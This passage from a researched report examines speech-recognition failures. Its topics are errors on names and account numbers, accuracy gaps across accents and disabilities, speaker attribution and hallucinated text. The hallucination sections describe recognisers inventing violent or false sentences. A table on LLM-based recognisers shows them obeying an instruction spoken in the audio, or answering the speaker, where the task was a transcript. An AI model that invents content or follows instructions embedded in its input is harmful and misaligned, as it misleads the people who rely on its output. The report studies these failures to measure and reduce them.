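The count of 1,341 errors excludes these passages, and it is probably too low for another reason. The three researchers made their reference transcript by correcting the recogniser's draft in turn, and they missed several errors in the early rounds despite their training in phonetics. Any error they never caught counts as a correct word. Those errors are most likely to be plausible ones, so the figure of 26.5% may also be too low.

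### Four places where a transcript can go wrong

A recogniser is only one part of the software that turns speech into finished text. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues streamed live dictation to eleven systems in October and November 2026 and sorted the errors into four levels. They work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, but they have published their English recordings and every system's transcripts, so others can check the results.

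| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The app discards audio and never sends it to the recogniser | A whispered sentence treated as silence |
| Recognition | Words come out wrong, go missing or appear from nowhere | "request" for "requests" |
| Language handling | One language of a two-language recording disappears | A sentence in Hindi written in Latin letters |
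| Output formatting | The words are right but their written form is not | "seven" for "7", or Urdu in the script used for Hindi |

Two systems with similar word error rates (WER) on clear speech can perform very differently on harder audio. On English dictated in a quiet room, Zoom's Scribe had a WER of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. When the same person whispered, Zoom's rate was 34.7% and OpenAI's 8.8%. Nearly all of the difference came from missing words. Zoom's system left out 28% of the words spoken, and OpenAI's left out 1%.

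The whispered test had only 16 messages from one speaker, so Mansoor and colleagues repeated it with recordings of 107 people who had read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Zoom's WER rose from 0.9% on normal speech to 25.0% on whispered speech, and OpenAI's from 1.3% to 2.1%. The pattern is therefore not limited to one voice. Few customers whisper to a company, but someone reading out a card number on a train may come close. A ranking based on normal speech doesn't show which system would transcribe that call accurately.

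Two AssemblyAI models cut off at least the last three words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages. Nothing in the transcripts marked the missing words, so a reader might easily take the text for the whole message.

Speech can also disappear before it reaches the recogniser. Many apps first run the audio through a voice activity detector. Researchers tested Whisper Large V3 with a widely used detector called Silero. When Silero only chose where to cut the audio, the word error rate on whispered speech was 10.1%. When it also discarded whatever it classed as silence, the rate rose to 51.4%, and 44.6% of the words were missing.

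The vocal cords don't vibrate during whispering, and Silero classed only 37% of the short slices of whispered audio as speech. Another detector, TEN, classed 79% of them as speech, and the WER was 10.7% when TEN was used to discard silence. Making Silero more sensitive helped only a little, and the WER was still 41.1% at the most lenient setting reported. Removing the detector can also cause errors, because Whisper sometimes invents text when it receives silence. A recogniser with a good score can therefore lose much of its accuracy because of the speech detector used with it.

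Transcription systems can also drop a second language from a recording. The researchers joined clips in two languages into single recordings, 100 of which paired English with another language. They counted a language as lost if the transcript kept less than a fifth of its words. With only English selected, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Deepgram's Nova-3 and the researchers' own installation of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings. With both languages selected, they still lost it in 33% to 46%. GPT-Live-Transcribe, OpenAI's streaming version of Whisper and Meta's recogniser lost it in at most 20%, even with only English selected.

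Sometimes the transcript left out the second language. In about a third of the 50 recordings that paired English with Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin, Deepgram's system wrote the other language in Latin letters, often as syllables that sounded similar to the speech. With only English selected, Whisper sometimes wrote an English translation instead. A translation is the hardest of these errors to notice, because the transcript reads as if the speaker had used English throughout. Each recording changed speaker as well as language after a 0.3-second pause, so the rates could be quite different for one person who switches language mid-call.

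Formatting errors seem minor by comparison, but they can cause problems when a program copies an order number into a database. Qwen3-ASR spelled out 68% of the numbers that should have been digits, while AssemblyAI's models turned about 41% of number words into digits. Most people would read either version without trouble, and the usual normalisation rules remove the difference before scoring.

### Names, account numbers and addresses

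A critical field is a name, number, date, dose, amount or negation that would change what someone does next if it were transcribed wrongly. These words are a small part of any conversation, so mistakes in them barely affect the word error rate (WER). In the dictation study, Deepgram's system correctly transcribed 81.4% of the words in names and 91.1% of other words. Names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so this gap added about 0.2 percentage points to its WER. The other systems also did worse on names, but by margins that could be due to chance.

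A recogniser can transcribe the same name correctly one time and wrongly another. In the recordings from Bradford and Leicester, CrisperWhisper transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. Its errors for "Bradford" included "Brazil" and "profile". It transcribed Barnoldswick, a town, as "battles were considered", and Gurmukhi, the script of Sikh scripture, as "good monkey".

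*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transcripts correctly record values such as account numbers, email addresses, doses and computer commands. The researchers invented 1,482 values of 26 types and wrote workplace messages around them. They had 85 people read the messages aloud, producing 300 recordings with about five values each. A transcript passes if a value differs only in formatting, such as "212 555 0104" written without hyphens. It fails if it has "500 micrograms" for "500 mg" or leaves the dot out of an email address.

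The test has two main scores. One is the share of all values that are right. The other, the task success rate, is stricter:

task success rate = recordings with every value right / all recordings

Of the 19 systems tested, GPT-Live-Transcribe did best. It got 91.8% of values right, but its task success rate, the share of recordings with every value right, was 68.7%. The second figure is much lower because recordings contain 4.94 values on average, and one wrong value is enough for a recording to fail. If each value independently has a 91.8% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.918^4.94, or 66%, which is close to the measured rate.

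AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had the lowest word error rate (WER), at 4.3% against 5.9% for GPT-Live-Transcribe, but it was not the best at transcribing values correctly. It got every value right in only 50.3% of recordings. Across the 19 systems, the rank correlation between WER and the share of correct values was −0.28, where −1 would mean that a lower WER always went with more correct values.

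That weak correlation depends partly on the scoring. The first version of the study reported a correlation of −0.73, but it tested fewer systems and used a WER that penalised some correct values for their format. The new WER counts a value as correct in either its spoken or its written form and ignores punctuation. Most of the hard values contain dots, slashes or hyphens, so the new WER misses many of the failures the test was built to find. The result still matters to buyers because public rankings also remove punctuation before scoring.

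Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the same test separately. Its *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) gives results for each type of value and covers 17 systems as of August. The table shows the types most likely to come up in a customer's call.

| Type of value | Number in the test | Right, worst system | Right, best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 89 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Amounts of money | 75 | 85.3% | 100% |
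| Names of people or teams | 18 | 88.9% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 60 | 76.7% | 100% |
| Account or record numbers | 65 | 72.3% | 96.9% |
| Email addresses | 65 | 35.4% | 78.5% |
| Postal addresses | 40 | 47.5% | 67.5% |

The best systems transcribe nearly all dates and amounts correctly but still get many addresses wrong. GPT-Live-Transcribe, again the most accurate overall, got 92.3% of account numbers, 78.5% of email addresses and 55.0% of postal addresses right. If errors in the three are independent, it would get all three right for about 40% of callers who give one of each.

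The choice of system also matters more here than word error rates suggest. AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro had the lowest score on both phone numbers and account numbers, although it got slightly more words right overall than GPT-Live-Transcribe.

Wrong values often look as plausible as correct ones. In an example published by Vals AI, GPT-4o transcribed the serial number SN-K8R-2001 as SN-KHR-2001, and "lakeroute" in a web address as "lakeroot". A reader can't spot either mistake without the recording or the original text.

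Real calls could be harder or easier than this test. The speakers read from scripts and pronounced every symbol, as in "double dash dry dash run" for a computer command, and they weren't on a phone line. Customers mumble, correct themselves and leave out the punctuation. On the other hand, a company can give its recogniser a customer list to match against and have it read values back to the caller, and the test included neither. A language model, GPT-5.5, decided whether each value passed, and a human reviewer agreed with it on all 200 decisions that Baumgartner and colleagues checked.

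Neither team gave the recordings to human transcribers. People also make mistakes with unfamiliar street names and long codes, so it's unclear whether a task success rate of 68.7% is better or worse than a person's.

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, a comparison of recognisers on African-accented English, found that multimodal language models, which accept audio as well as text, handled accents better but had trouble with specialist names and terms. The accuracy of commercial systems varied widely by country and field.

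### Why some speakers get worse transcripts

Transcription accuracy can vary widely between people of the same age from the same city. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, examined the same 13 men individually. The average WER was 9.88%, but individual rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. One man, whom they call Matthew, accounted for 399 of the 1,341 errors.

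Speed alone doesn't explain this, since Matthew spoke at 6.0 syllables a second and Nihal, who had the best transcript, spoke at 5.7. Nihal articulated each sound clearly, while Matthew slurred or dropped many sounds and often broke off in the middle of a word. CrisperWhisper transcribed 93% of "uh"s and "um"s correctly, but only 30% to 56% of broken-off and repeated words, depending on the type. Another man, Adeep, hesitated more than anyone else but had about an average number of errors, because his hesitations were mostly "um"s.

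The errors in a fourth man's transcript had more to do with his accent. Jake, from Bradford, shortened "the" almost to nothing, as many people in West Yorkshire do, and his vowels differed from those of standard English. Wormald and Harrington conclude that these features help to explain a bad transcript afterwards but don't reliably predict one. A company can't assume that a system that works for some people with an accent will work for another customer who has the same accent.

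Error rates still differ consistently between large groups of speakers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine open recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine. Since everyone used the same words, differences in vocabulary or grammar can't explain this. The table gives results for four of the recognisers.

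| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% |

Qwen3-ASR makes three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, while Whisper's error rates for the two groups are almost equal. Qwen3-ASR is still more accurate than Whisper for both groups, so a buyer who compared only the gaps would choose the worse recogniser. Average error rates alone would not show the gap.

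Three of the four recognisers in the table use a large language model as their decoder. Ginjala and colleagues tested whether such decoders, trained mostly on standard written English, would make racial gaps worse, and found that they didn't do so consistently. Granite-Speech 8B, which has such a decoder, had the smallest gap among the competitive systems, measured as the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest.

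The gap also depends on the recordings. In AppTek's role-played service calls, the same Qwen3-ASR model's error rate was only about one and a half times as high on African American English as on General American. The speaker groups were small, and accent isn't the same as ethnicity, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Tests in which everyone reads the same sentences from a screen can't show how a dialect's grammar affects transcription. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined this effect in 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Utterances that omitted the verb had a word error rate 10 to 14 percentage points higher than those that kept it. Dropping the last consonant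 of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly affected the transcription of that word alone.

Some of the increase may be harmless. If a recogniser adds the missing "is" to an eight-word sentence, the WER rises by 12.5 points but the meaning doesn't change. The transcript still misquotes the speaker, which matters in a witness statement. The five recognisers in the study were small or old, with overall error rates of 28.5% or more, so current systems probably show a smaller effect.

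Whether newer systems treat accents more equally is disputed, though developers often expect larger models and more data to close the gaps. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared mainstream American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two sets.

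This comparison is harsher than a buyer's experience would be, because it picks the worst accent each time and includes systems that nobody would choose for English calls. The largest setback, a rise of 65 points on one accent, came with Meta's MMS, which was built to cover more than a thousand languages. The study includes no systems released in 2026. But it shows that a new model can be worse for some customers than the one it replaces, even when its headline score improves. A company that upgrades its recogniser needs to test the new version on its own callers' accents.

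There is less evidence on age. According to *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 8.6% on spontaneous speech by elderly people. About half of the errors were missing words, often hesitations. Spontaneous speech raises error rates at any age, so that figure alone doesn't show that age is the cause. *WildElder* (2025), a collection of Chinese recordings, provides clearer evidence, as the error rate was fairly stable between the ages of 70 and 85 and much higher after that.

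Before old age, the effect of age on error rates seems to depend on the system. In the sentences read by Americans, Whisper Large v3 had its highest error rate, 11.4%, with people aged 46 to 65, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had its lowest, 2.8%, with the same age group. Children are harder for recognisers trained mainly on adults. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports markedly higher error rates for children than for the adults talking with them.

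Accuracy differs most for people with speech disabilities. Dysarthria is a disorder in which nervous system damage weakens or disrupts control of the speech muscles. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people whose dysarthria came from cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had error rates of 1% to 2%, as good as for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong.

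Only two speakers had mild dysarthria and four had severe, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to the small sample. Multimodal language models, which might have guessed unclear words from context, did no better on severe dysarthria than conventional recognisers. A prompt asking for a verbatim transcript lowered GPT-4o's error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because the model stopped switching to other languages.

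Alsayegh and Masood used services available in 2025, and newer ones may do better. People who don't know the speaker also struggle to understand severe dysarthria, and the study had no human transcribers to compare with. But a human call handler can ask a yes-or-no question or offer to continue by email, while a voice agent that receives the wrong words half the time may not detect the mistakes.

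### Who said what

A call transcript also has to show who is speaking. "I'll cover the fee" is a promise if the agent says it and an acceptance if the customer does. Word error rate does not count speaker errors, so a transcript with every word right and every speaker label swapped scores a perfect 0%.

The software that assigns speech to speakers performs what engineers call diarisation. It finds the stretches of audio that contain speech and groups them by voice. Its usual score, the diarisation error rate, is a share of time instead of a share of words:

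diarisation error rate = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speech time

Missed speech is talk that the software classified as silence, a false alarm is noise classified as talk, and speaker confusion is talk attributed to the wrong person. *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization Across Lifespan* (2026) found that models trained only on adults missed a lot of speech by children and older people. Additional training on those age groups reduced both missed speech and false alarms. Speaker confusion rose slightly, probably because the software had more speech to assign. A low confusion rate can therefore be misleading if the software never detected the quieter person.

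A separate diarisation step can also set different start and end times for a word than the recogniser does, which may put the last word of a question into the other person's answer. In the study of children and adults, a single model learned to transcribe the words and label the speaker's role together. Its error rate for multi-speaker transcripts was about 4 to 6 percentage points lower than that of the best alternative. Neither this study nor the one on age groups used customer calls, so the size of the problem there is unclear.

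Overlapping talk makes transcription harder. An ordinary recogniser writes a single line of text, so when a customer interrupts an agent, one person's words may go missing or end up in the middle of the other's sentence. Harrington and colleagues used extracts with only one voice because recognisers are known to struggle with several voices. Their error rate of about 10% therefore includes no mistakes of this kind, and would probably have been higher for the full conversations.

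The dictation study by Mansoor and colleagues used recordings of audiobook sentences played in a room while several other people talked, with the microphone some distance away. The systems had word error rates between 38.7% and 94.9%, mostly from missing words. Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips. A phone held to the mouth picks up far less background noise, so the test is closer to a speakerphone call in a busy office than to an ordinary call.

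Many phone systems can avoid much of this trouble by recording the caller and the agent on separate channels. The channel then identifies the speaker, and an interruption on one side doesn't cover the words on the other. Separate channels don't help when two people share a phone, or when a doctor records a consultation with a single microphone. The software then has to work out from the voices alone whether the patient or the patient's husband said "I stopped taking it".

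## Invented text in machine transcripts

A hallucination is transcript text with no basis in the audio, such as "Thank you for watching!" added to a patient's sentence. Writing "gun" for "gum" is a mishearing, because the words sound alike. Hallucinations can be hard to notice because they are usually fluent and the words around them are often correct.

### How a decoder writes words nobody said

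Suppose a caller says "I'd like to check my balance" and then spends eight seconds looking for a bank card while a fan hums. After writing the sentence, the decoder has to choose the next token, which can be a special token that ends the transcript. The fan noise doesn't favour any particular word, so the choice depends mainly on what tended to follow such sentences in the training data. If "please" scores slightly higher than the end token, the decoder writes "please" and bases its next choice partly on that word. It can add a whole sentence this way, using almost no information from the audio.

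Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, points out that the decoder has no token for silence and can only stop writing. Developers mostly train recognisers on recordings cut to contain speech, so the correct transcript is empty in very few training examples. Whisper Large v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without speech.

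Bad captions probably make this worse. Whisper's training audio came from the web, as Sridhar and Wu note in *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025), and web captions don't always match the sound. If the caption over a video's closing music reads "Thank you for watching", the model learns to write that phrase when it receives music. Some of the phrases that models invent fit this explanation. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives the answers of several models that were asked what the speaker says in a clip with no intelligible speech. MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!" Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a sentence about a movie, so captions can't explain every case.

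The decoder's reliance on its own output also causes repetition loops. Once a transcript contains "oh oh oh", another "oh" is a likely continuation. When Ginjala and colleagues masked 30% of the audio in their recordings of read sentences, Whisper Small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. Most insertions from Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, were phonetic garble, and under 2% were loops.

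In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed the last stage of the encoder in two recognisers that don't use an LLM. The transcripts became garbled or repetitive, but none of the 354 they judged contained fluent invented text. This supports the view that long, fluent inventions come from what a decoder has learned about language.

Recognisers without an LLM can also invent short phrases. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people marked the invented words in seven recognisers' transcripts of difficult clips from earnings calls. Nvidia's Parakeet, which has no LLM, invented text in 33.7% of the clips, and ten stock phrases accounted for 83% of its inventions. Common inventions across all seven systems included "you", "okay" and "thank you".

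Researchers can sometimes see that a model has stopped following the audio by looking at how much weight it gives each part of the recording when producing each token. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, plotted these weights for Voxtral-3B, an LLM that accepts audio. The weight moved steadily from the start of the recording to the end in a correct transcript, but stayed near the beginning in a hallucinated one while the model kept producing text.

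### Speakers with aphasia and speakers who stutter

The best-known study of hallucination, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's Whisper service as it was in April and May 2023, using 13,140 short recordings. The recordings came from interviews in which 437 people described pictures, retold fairy tales or talked about their lives. Some had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke, and the rest were a control group without it.

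Whisper's invented text often changed from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed every recording twice, once in April and once in May. They then checked by hand the pairs of transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. After one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the April transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the May transcript added an instruction about egg wash.

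Hallucinations appeared in at least one run for 187 recordings (1.4%). The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Across both runs, 312 of about 26,000 transcripts (1.2%) contained hallucinations. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

The researchers classed 38% of the 312 hallucinations as harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%. In one case, a speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". False associations, such as invented names, relatives or illnesses, appeared in 13%, and what the researchers call false authority, such as web links or thanks to viewers, appeared in 8%. Many readers would find "Thanks for watching" odd rather than harmful, but even without the false authority category,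 at least 30% of the hallucinations would count as harmful.

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that long pauses triggered hallucinations. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, though, recordings with hallucinations had only slightly different silent shares from those without. Among speakers with aphasia, the averages were 42.4% and 40.6%. In the researchers' statistical model, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of a hallucination by only about 28%. Pauses therefore seem to be one of several causes.

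By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 recordings. A new check of 250 randomly chosen recordings found one new case. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 recordings. But the researchers had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the result isn't a fair measure of the other services, which may fail on different audio.

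Whisper invented text much more often when speakers stuttered. Sridhar and Wu tested it on 2,621 three-second podcast clips. Whisper Large v2 invented text in 22.6% of the clips in which the speaker repeated a sound, as in "j-j-just". Its successor, Large v3, did so in 6.9% of them.

| Type of clip | Whisper Large v2 | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speech | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| All stuttered speech | 14% | 2.9% |
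| Stuttered speech with sound repetitions | 22.6% | 6.9% |

Some of the invented text was degrading. For example, Large v3 transcribed a stuttered "earth" as a string of "oink"s. Large v2 tended to add stock phrases or blocks of unrelated text, while Large v3 more often added a word or two to complete a sentence.

Three-second clips give a recogniser little context, so these rates would probably be lower on whole conversations. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Like Koenecke and colleagues, Sridhar and Wu looked for differences between two runs, and also for transcripts with more than four added words. If Large v3 added the same one or two words in both runs, their software wouldn't have flagged the clip.

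OpenAI will shut down the hosted Whisper model behind these results, along with several newer transcribers, on 26 February 2027, according to its *Speech to text* guide. Anyone can still run the open version, and Zolkepli reports that people download Large v3 about 4.6 million times a month.

### Failures of recognisers built on large language models

An LLM decoder can translate, answer questions and follow instructions, and it sometimes does these things when it should be transcribing. In *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe four patterns they studied in speech that mixes Mandarin and English. The examples below are illustrations, not transcripts from their tests.

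| Pattern | What the caller says | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|---|
| Unasked translation | "My dingdan hasn't arrived" (*dingdan* is Mandarin for "order") | "My order hasn't arrived" |
| Obeying an instruction | "Please translate this into Mandarin: my parcel is late" | Only the Mandarin for "my parcel is late" |
| Unsupported repetition | "I've been waiting since Monday" | "I've been waiting since Monday since Monday since Monday", and so on |
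| Large deletion | A minute-long complaint that starts with "Listen carefully" | "Listen carefully" |

Translation and deletion aren't strictly hallucinations, since a translation is based on the audio and a deletion adds nothing. Kuang and colleagues group all four errors together because in each, the model's learned language patterns or its interpretation of the task override the audio.

In *Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025), Shabtay, Kons and colleagues trained an LLM to answer spoken questions about pictures and then asked it to transcribe speech. Before the question-answering training, the model's word error rate on audiobooks was 7.4%. Afterwards it was about 85%, and on recordings of questions it exceeded 100%, mostly because the model tried to answer the speaker. This is an extreme case from a research model tuned for another job, and a commercial transcriber should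 do much better. But it shows that asking an LLM for a transcript may not be enough to make it produce one.

LLM-based recognisers also differ in how they fail. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into recordings, repetition made up 31% to 43% of the extra words in Granite-Speech's transcripts but less than 4% of those in Qwen3-ASR's. Granite-Speech compresses the audio more heavily before passing it to the LLM, which may leave the LLM with less detail.

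### Why the published rates can't be compared

Published hallucination rates range from a few per hundred thousand recordings to nearly every recording. Much of this range comes from what researchers count and which audio they use.

| Study | Audio | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Standard test recordings in Chinese and English | Transcript over 50% longer than the reference, with no word in common | 0.003% to 1.778% |
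| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews, with and without aphasia | Added text that varied between two runs, confirmed by people | 1.4% |
| Waldendorf and colleagues | European Parliament speeches in English | Combined score for wrong words and changed meaning above a threshold | 1.1% |
| Waldendorf and colleagues | Telephone conversations | The same | 15.8% to 20.6% |
| Barański and colleagues | Earnings-call clips on which recognisers disagreed | Words that people judged unlike anything in the audio | 21.4% to 43.8% |
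| Zolkepli | Room noise without speech | Any word | 61.9% for Whisper Large v3 |

Xie, Song and colleagues (2026) report the lowest hallucination rates in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, where they tested their own recogniser and six others. Fun-ASR-nano, a small LLM-based system, hallucinated on 0.014% of English recordings and 0.397% of recordings that mixed Chinese and English. The highest rate in the study was 1.778%, for the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni on mixed speech.

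The 0.014% rate is a hundredth of the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper*, but the definition used by Xie and colleagues would exclude most of the hallucinations in that study. Under their definition, a transcript doesn't count as a hallucination if it shares even one word with the speech. The transcript in the bread example was more than twice as long as the speech, but it would not count because it contained "the", "bread", "and" and "butter", which the speaker did say. Whisper usually transcribed the real speech well before adding to it, so the definition would exclude even most of the violent text it invented.

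Waldendorf and colleagues' method has the opposite problem, because it can count ordinary mishearings as hallucinations. They added the WER to a score for change of meaning and classed any transcript with a total above 0.7 as a hallucination. The bread transcript qualifies because its two substitutions and nine insertions, against six spoken words, give a WER of 183%. But a transcript with five of six words misheard also qualifies, even if the recogniser added nothing. On parliamentary speeches, human judges considered 98% of the flagged transcripts to be hallucinations, but the rule found only 44% of all the hallucinations. Nobody checked the rule on the telephone conversations, where ordinary mishearings are more common, so the rates of 15.8% and 20.6% may include many of these.

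Faulty reference transcripts can also make correctly transcribed speech look like a hallucination. In one French recording about floods, Voxtral-3B's transcript said that the disasters had killed eighty people and cost more than 500 million euros, but the reference mentioned neither figure. The model may have invented the figures, which would be a serious error, or the speaker may have said them. The English references in the same collection sometimes leave out spoken words, and Waldendorf and colleagues didn't have people check the automatic labels.

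Measured rates of invented text can depend on whether punctuation counts. *AURA* (2026) reports one rate that counts any output for audio without speech, including punctuation, and another that counts only text left after normalisation. For Whisper Large v3 on Zolkepli's room-noise recordings, the first rate was 100% and the second was 61.9%. An earlier study by Barański's group found that the same model produced text for 40.3% of inputs without speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Barański's group also found that clip length affected the rate.

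The choice of audio affects the failure rate just as much as the definition does. Zolkepli searched transcripts from several audio collections for long loops of repeated text and for words where a detector found no speech. The failure rate was 54.7% on YouTube clips with heavy background noise, 2.9% on meetings, 0.4% on earnings calls and 0.05% on parliamentary speeches. A company whose callers wait on hold with an open microphone can't rely on a rate measured on neatly cut speech.

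In *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025), OpenAI says that its December 2025 transcriber produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 on an internal test with noise and silence. OpenAI gives only this relative figure, so buyers can't tell how many hallucinations remained.

### Reducing inventions inside the model

Developers often try to keep hallucinations out of transcripts by removing silence before transcription or deleting phrases the model is known to invent afterwards. Whisper's own software can also discard doubtful text, but Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program that companies use to run such models, doesn't offer those settings. Developers can instead change how the model chooses words or how they train it.

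Kuang and colleagues used a method called acoustic reranking to change how the model chooses words. At each step, the software keeps the most probable token and any other that is at least 55% as probable. It then picks the one that best fits the parts of the audio to which the model is giving most weight. For example, if the model gives "not" a probability of 0.50 and "now" 0.30 after "please do", "now" is 60% as probable as "not", so the software chooses between them by their audio scores. If "now" had a probability of 0.20, it would be only 40% as probable, and the software would write "not" whatever the audio scores.

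The researchers tested the method on 8,800 known failures from four recognisers. These were stress tests, so they don't show how common such failures are. Depending on the recogniser, reranking removed 38.8% to 57.1% of the failures, meaning that the detector no longer flagged them. Of the 3,997 removed failures, only 28.8% became faithful transcripts, with at most a tenth of the content wrong. Another 52.0% became ordinary recognition errors, and the rest were still serious failures on closer inspection. Overall, about 13% of the original failures became faithful transcripts.

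On English audiobooks, the method changed the WER only slightly, by between −0.03 and +0.11 percentage points. The probability limit is essential, because using the audio score to select from the whole vocabulary raised the WER by more than 600 points. The method can't stop a transcript from ending too early once the model has selected the end token. Kuang and colleagues measured the side effects only on standard recordings, so the effect on accuracy in noisy calls is unknown.

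Xie and colleagues changed the training instead. When developers train an encoder and an LLM together, the encoder can start to represent likely meanings and lose information about sounds. The researchers therefore began by training the encoder to identify phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. While that training continued, they taught the LLM to work with fixed copies of the encoder, replacing each copy with a newer one as the encoder improved. They trained the two together only after these steps.

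Including the stage with fixed copies lowered the hallucination rate from 0.198% to 0.122% on Chinese dialects and from 0.356% to 0.261% on mixed speech. It also improved accuracy, lowering the error rate on English from 3.79% to 3.34%. However, it makes training more complicated, and a company that has bought a finished recogniser can't apply it. The evidence on hallucinations in English is also weak, because every system had a rate of either 0.007% or 0.014%, which probably means one or two recordings out of about 14,000.

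Training a model on audio without speech can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained this way. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise recordings, but it correctly transcribed just 41.1% of the stock phrases when people actually said them, compared with 69.8% for the original Whisper. Its WER on English audiobooks was 10.6%, compared with 3.5% for the original, although specialising in Malay may explain part of the difference.

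Zolkepli addressed this by adding synthetic recordings of the same phrases, so that the training data contained "thank you for watching" both as a mistake to avoid and as speech to transcribe. The best model trained this way wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise recordings (2.4%) and correctly transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases. On a harder set of real recordings without voices, it still wrote words for 47.8%, down from 99.9%.

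### What people do when they can't hear

A human transcriber who can't make out a passage can mark it as inaudible. In *HALAS*, a third annotator settled disagreements between the first two, corrected the reference transcripts and marked 14% of the clips as inaudible. These clips were unusually difficult, so that figure is a poor guide to ordinary calls.

People also leave words out without marking them. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), the Microsoft study of telephone conversations, found that professional transcribers omitted more words than the recogniser but substituted fewer. The researchers suggest that the transcribers may have avoided writing words they were unsure of or been working fast. The word they most often left out was "I", which is easy to miss in quick speech.

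People, like decoders, use context to fill in unclear sounds. *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019) found that people missed 0.6% to 0.8% of words in broadcast news, and the recogniser missed 2.3%. The researchers think people inferred words that speakers hadn't fully pronounced. In the telephone study, people missed more words than the machine did, so how often transcribers guess probably depends on the recording and their instructions.

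In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), judges saw a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance, and even technical experts found it hard to tell which was which. The recogniser in that test predates today's LLM decoders, so the result doesn't show that people invent sentences as Whisper does. None of these studies measured how often human transcribers add a sentence that nobody said.

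In the most recent comparison, *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people transcribed short recordings with heavy background noise. They could replay the audio and had to tag any words they couldn't understand. They got 85.6% of the words right, while the speech recognisers Parakeet and Whisper Large v3 Turbo got 95.0% and 94.1%. On clean recordings, the people got 95.1%, Parakeet 97.0% and Whisper 98.1%.

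The recognisers were clearly better at recovering words from noise, at least compared with these participants, who weren't described as professional transcribers. But the scoring treats a word marked as unclear the same as a wrong word. If a caller says "fifty pounds", tagging "fifty" as unclear counts as one error, and so does writing "fifteen". Guessing can therefore improve a listener's score but never worsen it, even though a wrong amount may do more harm than a marked gap to someone relying on the transcript. In the researchers' larger set of recordings, where software had first tried to remove the noise, Whisper models left out the fewest words but inserted the most when the original noise was heavy. One Whisper transcript contained so much repetition that its WER exceeded 2,000%.

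## How automated call agents work and where calls fail

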